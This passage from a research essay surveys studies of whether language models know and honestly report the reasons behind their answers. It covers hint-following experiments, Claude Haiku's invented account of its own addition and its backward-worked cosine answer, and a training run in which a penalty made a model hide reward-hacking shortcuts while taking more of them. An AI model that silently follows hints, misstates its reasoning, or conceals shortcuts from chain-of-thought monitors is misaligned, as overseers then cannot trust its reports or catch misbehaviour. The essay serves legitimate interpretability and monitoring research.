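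### Information that a model holds but may not use

A probe is a separate classifier trained on examples labelled with the right answers. It can use any pattern that correlates with those answers, even if nothing in the model responds to it. Rubin and colleagues' probe could partly locate an injection even in an untrained network. Similarly, a probe could detect an applicant's postcode in a loan model's internal state simply because the postcode was on the application form, whether or not it affected the decision.

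Kirin tried to use readable information to improve the model's answers. Seven ways of choosing a direction and adding it to Ouro-RLTT's internal states changed what the model wrote but didn't consistently make it right more often. Using a probe or Ouro's own exit gate to decide which puzzles got extra loops didn't reliably beat assigning the loops at random, though this test had only 50 puzzles. A probe could still help someone outside the model decide which answers to accept. When Kirin accepted only the 70% of answers rated highest by a probe that read the reasoning up to the final answer line, 92.6% of them were correct. Selecting answers by features such as length and token confidence gave 88.4%.

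These failures don't prove that the model ignores the information, because the experiments were small and the direction that best predicts success may not be the one that affects the model's later layers. Kirin uses the prefix "proto" because the probe's success doesn't show that the model has access to what the probe finds.

When solving a task, a model may use nearly all the relevant information that a simple probe can read from its internal states. *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models* (Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) tested Ouro on working out the output of small logic circuits, where guessing would be right half the time. Ouro was right 64.2% of the time, and a probe on its internal states was right 67.4% of the time. The gap could be wider for information about how the model's reasoning is going, because training rewards the model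 for answering correctly and not for saying how likely it is to succeed.

A model may be unable to report information that it uses, such as the line lengths that Claude tracked while writing. Wang and Reid warn that the Jacobian lens can't detect a concept that the model holds but that doesn't influence the next token, so an empty reading doesn't show that the concept is absent.

### Models that differ only in their loops

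None of these tests of self-knowledge compares two models that differ only in looping. Qwen3.6 27B has about ten times as many learned numbers as Ouro and was trained differently. Gan's one-loop and eight-loop models are the closest to a matched pair, but both started from a model that had learned to predict text with four loops, which may have put the one-loop model at a disadvantage. The eight-loop model also needed 7.7 times as much computing time.

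Ouro and Huginn are also small, and small models without loops can fail tests of injected thoughts that larger ones pass. The two models' weak results may therefore be poor evidence about looped models the size of Astra, which only OpenAI could test in this way.

Researchers have already built better-matched pairs to study other abilities. Le and colleagues describe a comparison between a model that ran 12 layers twice and one with 24 separate layers, both trained on the same amount of text. The looped model scored higher on maths word problems (34.3 against 29.3) but was slightly worse at predicting text. Zhu and colleagues found that small models stored about two bits of factual knowledge per learned number with or without loops, but that the looped models were better at combining facts.

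Researchers could run the injection and self-prediction tests on a similar pair of models, one that runs 12 layers four times and one with 48 separate layers. Both would do about the same computation for each token, so any advantage for the looped model would have to come from what it learned by reusing its layers. A third model that ran 12 layers only once would show how much the extra depth helps when the number of parameters stays the same.

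## Does written reasoning state the reasons behind the answer?

A looped model does its extra computation internally, whereas a model that writes out its reasoning produces text that people can read. That text may be part of the computation, so that a different text would have led to a different answer. It may also accurately describe what the answer depended on. Either can be true without the other, though people often treat them as the same thing.

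Suppose the postcode determines the loan-screening model's refusal before the model writes anything. It then writes "Her postcode is the problem" and refuses. The sentence is true, but the model would still refuse if you deleted it. Now suppose the postcode only makes the model more likely to find fault with the application, and it writes "Her income is too low for this loan". Later passes take that sentence as input, and it leads to a refusal. If you changed "too low" to "high enough", she would get the loan. The sentence caused the refusal, but it left out the postcode that led the model to write it.

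*CASE* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a chain, Z → X → Y, in which the question Z affects the answer Y only through the written reasoning X. The first loan decision doesn't meet this definition because it bypasses the text. The second does, because the postcode affects the decision only through the sentence about income. The definition therefore covers whether the answer is computed through the text, but a text can meet it and still mislead a reader about the reasons for the answer.

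### How Claude adds 36 and 59

An explanation that a model writes after its answer can't have helped produce that answer, so the only question is whether the explanation is true. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues compared one such explanation with the mechanism it was supposed to describe in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, by building an approximate copy of it out of recognisable features and tracing which features activated which.

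Haiku adds 36 and 59 in a single pass, using two parallel routes. One route estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 57 activate a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates another for a sum near 92. The other route finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate an entry in a kind of memorised addition table, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the routes give 95, which neither could determine alone, since 91 is also near 92 and 85 also ends in 5.

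When the researchers asked how it had got 95, Haiku wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. Schools teach this method, but the tracing showed that Haiku had used the two parallel routes, even in that same conversation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through whatever adjustments made its answers more accurate, so its explanation didn't have to match its method.

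They also showed that the addition table affects Haiku's output. Haiku had to predict the year in a citation to an academic journal. The journal started in 1960 and the volume number was 36, so the year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. Haiku used the same table entry to predict it. When the researchers replaced that entry with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Even then it captured only a small part of the mechanism, so it could have missed a carrying step. Haiku might also have taken "how did you get that?" as a request to show that the sum was right. Ericsson and Simon would expect a person to do no better when asked about a well-practised skill. The case is still useful as an example of a model describing a plausible, correct method instead of the one it used.

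Reasoning that comes before the answer can misstate its source too. In another test, the user asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and mentioned getting 4 by hand. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8 and used that figure to reach its answer. The true value is about 0.755. The tracing showed that Haiku had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting the result as the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved Haiku away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Haiku changed its working to arrive at the new one. When the problem used the square root of 64, which Haiku can work out, it wrote 8 whatever answer the user suggested.

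### Hints that change the answer

Tracing a mechanism like this is slow, so most researchers instead add a reason to the prompt and check whether the model mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues, such as worked examples in which the correct answer was always in the same position. The models' answers shifted towards the cue, but their explanations never mentioned it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omission.

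*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influencing the answer if the model switched to the hinted one. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged depending on the hint. The five kinds of written hint changed the answer about a third of the time.

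| What the hint said | Answers changed | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| This is the answer in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

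The overall acknowledgement rate was 69.7%, but models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models didn't reliably score higher. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its 2025 figure. Young thinks the difference probably comes from more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement, and possibly an updated model.

The measured acknowledgement rate depends heavily on how acknowledgement is defined. When Young used a method that first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes", the rate for the professor hint was 97.3% instead of 53.9%. Written reasoning can mention the professor and then support the same answer on other grounds. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates these cases by labelling a hint "influential" only if some step in the reasoning uses it as a reason, which is the stricter standard a reason report has to meet.

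The last row of the table shows how a reason report can come without reason evaluation. In most of those cases, the model acknowledged relying on an answer that someone had obtained without permission, and gave that answer anyway. It had identified a reason that many people would reject, but it didn't change course. (The hint did tell the model to use the information, so it may simply have been obedient.)

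By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the final answers shown to users. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression, though final answers may leave out the hint just because they are short.

Reasoning can also leave something out without saying anything false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might make a model examine option C more closely and find arguments that lead it to choose C. Those arguments would then be part of the explanation. But in Young's experiment, the hinted answers were all wrong and the model had chosen other answers without the hint, so a reader who saw only the arguments would not learn that the hint had changed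 the answer.

Models may acknowledge a hint more often when it conflicts with their own conclusions, because a hint that agrees with their working leaves them little to explain. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### Hints that take work to follow

In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that models would find it hard to hide their use of a hint if following it took more computation than fits in one pass, because they would have to write the computation down. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), Dhoot, Hao and Roe tested this on eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

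The simple hint was a tag containing a wrong answer. The complex hint was a puzzle whose solution was a wrong answer. One puzzle numbers the letters from A = 0 and asks for the remainder when X + D is divided by 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, the remainder is 2, and the hinted option is C. The researchers tested each model only on questions it could usually answer correctly. They also subtracted the rate at which it picked the hinted option without any hint, because a model that picks C by chance has not used the hint and has nothing to acknowledge.

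All eleven models silently followed simple hints more often than expected by chance. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b to 38 in GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the excess fell to 5 points in GPT-5.5 and was close to zero in most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but it nearly always wrote out the calculation.

Dhoot and colleagues can't tell whether the models were unable to solve the puzzles without writing out the steps or became less willing to follow a hint once they had to reason about it. They also counted a complex hint as disclosed if the model wrote out the calculation. This is good evidence that the model did the calculation in the text, but a model could write the calculation without stating that it chose C for that reason.

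A model may be able to solve a task without writing even if other models need written steps for it. Most of the models needed written steps for puzzles based on multiplying large numbers, but writing raised Opus 4.8's accuracy by at most 12 points. The answer to these puzzles is the remainder after dividing the product by 4, which depends only on the last two digits of each number, so a model that has found this shortcut needs to write very little. Researchers therefore have to measure what each new model can do without writing before they rely on its written steps.

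Models usually wrote out their working, even for puzzles they could have solved at once. Silent following stayed at or below 30% for every combination of model and puzzle type. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training has made writing a habit. If so, further training could remove that habit.

### Changing the written steps

Changing the text is a more direct way to test whether it contributes to the computation. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that a model had solved in at least three written steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. The table shows how Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024, continued.

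| Questions | Usual accuracy | Ignored the altered step | Openly corrected it | Reached a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Harder reasoning | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The text mattered more on tasks that were harder for the model. Jia and Mu altered numbers in the maths problems and inserted false statements in the others. This difference could have explained the trend, but when they also altered numbers in harder arithmetic problems, the model went wrong 64.5% of the time, compared with about 4% in school maths. A model trained specifically to reason was misled less often.

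The 94.5% on school maths shows that the model could do without one particular step of its reasoning. The question and the earlier steps were still there, so it could work out the missing step again. Deleting all the steps might have had a larger effect, so the result doesn't show that the reasoning was useless.

Editing the written reasoning can also exaggerate how much a model relied on it. A model may follow an altered step because it is now in the text, even though it reached its original answer some other way. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) avoided this problem by changing the model's internal state at a step and leaving the text unchanged. The models followed chains of facts about invented names, such as "The guardian of Velt is Grunkum" (the names here are mine), and wrote down each name they reached.

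The researchers ran a second version of each problem in which one step led to a different name. They copied the model's internal state at that name into the original run, at the position of the original name, and left the visible text unchanged. In 76.9% of cases, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, changed its final answer to the one the other name implied. Copying the same state to a random position did this 11.3% of the time, and changing the fact in the prompt did it 83% of the time, so the written steps influenced the answer nearly as much as the facts in the prompt did. Editing the visible name changed the answer in 88.2% of cases, which suggests that text editing exaggerates the influence of the written steps.

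In this task, the model usually computed the answer through its written text, which also stated the step that mattered. None of the other experiments comes closer to showing both at once, but the researchers had told the model to write every step, and looking up names doesn't involve weighing reasons. The result was also weaker in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, where the rate fell from 68.4% for chains of two facts to 29.7% for chains of six.

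Jia and Mu found signs that models rely more on their written reasoning when problems are harder, but Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did not. The difference may come from the tasks. A model can redo a step of an easy school arithmetic problem from the question, but it has to follow even a short chain of invented names link by link.

### What training does to the text

Dhoot and colleagues also gave simple hints to versions of the open model OLMo 3 from successive stages of training. After it had learned to imitate worked examples, the model followed the hint 19% of the time and did not acknowledge it in 43% of those cases. In one reply it calculated C, noted that the metadata gave B, and wrote "I'll go with B, but I'm not sure why". After preference training, it followed the hint less often (15%), but did not acknowledge it in 57% of those cases. It now tended to find a new argument for the hinted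 answer and present it as its own insight.

Macar and colleagues found that preference training made a related OLMo model better at reporting injected thoughts. Training that improves a model's monitoring of its internal states can evidently fail to improve its reports of the reasons behind its answers, or make those reports worse.

Developers can also make written reasoning less informative by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning the reward without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026) quotes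 the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong.

The run didn't contribute to any released model. The model mentioned shortcuts less often in its reasoning, even though signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning them at about the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

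An example with an invented starting rate shows how this weakens the text as evidence. Suppose the model takes shortcuts in 200 of 1,000 solutions at the start of training and leaves 11.2% of them, about 22, unmentioned. Adding the 800 proper solutions gives 822 that mention no shortcut, of which 2.7% contain one. If shortcuts then rise by 26%, to 252, and the model leaves 36.4% of them unmentioned, about 92 of the 840 solutions that mention no shortcut contain one, or 11%. Fewer solutions now mention a shortcut (about 160, down from 178), but a solution that mentions none is about four times as likely to contain one.

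A model can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. Training reinforces whichever change earns more reward, so a model can stop mentioning its shortcuts without deliberately concealing them. OpenAI had already experimented with such penalties, and its 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring* found that rewarding a model for reasoning that passed a monitor's check could make it more capable and better behaved, as long as the pressure was light. Dhoot and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that training against a monitor can make reasoning obscure while the penalised behaviour continues.

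The same problem would affect any attempt to measure reflection by reading a model's reasoning. If developers rewarded a model for writing that it had examined its reasons, it would write this more often, and readers would learn little about whether it had examined them. Gurnee and colleagues also trained Claude to write reflective text, but they judged the result by its behavior on other tasks, where nobody asked it to reflect.

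### When a model writes "wait"

Self-correction is the part of written reasoning that looks most like reason evaluation. A model writes a step, then "wait" and an objection, and continues differently. The objection may have caused the change. Or the model's internal states may have already determined the change before the objection was written, so that the objection only describes it. The model may also write "wait" out of habit and reach the same answer it would have reached otherwise.

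Even counting self-corrections is difficult. Jia and Mu first searched for words such as "wait" and "actually", but this produced many errors, so they used another model to classify the replies. Of the replies that reached the right answer, this classifier labelled between 4% and 89% as silently ignoring the altered step, depending on how they worded its instructions. Two people read a sample of 500 replies and agreed with each other 97.4% of the time. They judged that many of the replies the classifier had counted as self-corrections had just ignored the altered step.

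Jia and Mu also trained a probe on Gemma's internal states around the altered step. It predicted with 75% accuracy whether the model would ignore, correct or follow the step, which suggests that the model's response may be partly determined before it writes its objection. But when they shifted the internal states in the directions the probe had found, the model's behaviour mostly stayed the same, so those directions probably didn't determine the response.

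The word "wait" can also introduce a refusal to reconsider. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes attempts to help a model by inserting hints into its unfinished reasoning. The model often stopped reasoning, or began the next paragraph with "Wait", "But" or "Actually", dismissed the hint and went back to its earlier approach. It used more of the hints when the researchers rewrote them in its own style and added questions for it to answer, but it still ignored some.

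In Jia and Mu's experiment, the altered steps were always wrong, so a model that rejected every inserted step would have seemed excellent at correcting errors. Experimenters could check for this by also inserting correct steps. A model that evaluates what it reads should reject mainly the incorrect ones.

The best evidence that a correction matters comes from tasks that a model can't do without writing. One of Dhoot and colleagues' puzzles starts with the number 3 and applies the same rule three times: multiply by 83, add 15, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. The correct sequence is 3, 70, 5, 42. Dividing 42 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which stands for C.

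Suppose a model mistakenly writes 71 instead of 70. If it carries on from there, it gets 88 and then 44, which stands for A, but if it writes "Wait, that should be 70" and continues with 5 and 42, it gets C. Suppose also that it does no better than chance on such puzzles when it has to answer immediately. Then it is very unlikely to have worked out C in advance and added the correction for show, so the later steps must have used the corrected number. Researchers could confirm this by changing the 70 after "wait" to 72 and checking whether the rest of the calculation follows. Jia and Mu's results on harder arithmetic suggest that the rest often would follow.

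A written correction is also available to the whole network, unlike one that forms late in a pass. The word "wait" may still do nothing by itself, since the next step depends on the corrected number.

There is also some evidence that writing helps models abandon bad reasons. In the final version of OLMo 3, simple hints, which are poor reasons for choosing an answer, raised the choice of the hinted answer by 19 percentage points when the model had to answer at once, but by only 7 when it could reason first. In the version from immediately after preference training, writing made almost no difference to the hints' effect. The final model may have relied less on the hints without evaluating them, because solving the question properly would have had the same effect.

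Unlike the number puzzle, many decisions that people want explained take no long calculation. Refusing a loan because of a postcode is more like following the simple hints that GPT-5.5 often used without mentioning them. Suppose the loan model writes "Wait, a postcode is a poor reason to refuse someone" and then approves the application. To find out whether that sentence changed the decision, researchers would have to remove it, keep the rest of the text the same, and see whether the model refused the loan. If the model still approved it, the sentence might still accurately report a judgement the model had already made internally, and researchers would have to look for that judgement in its internal states.
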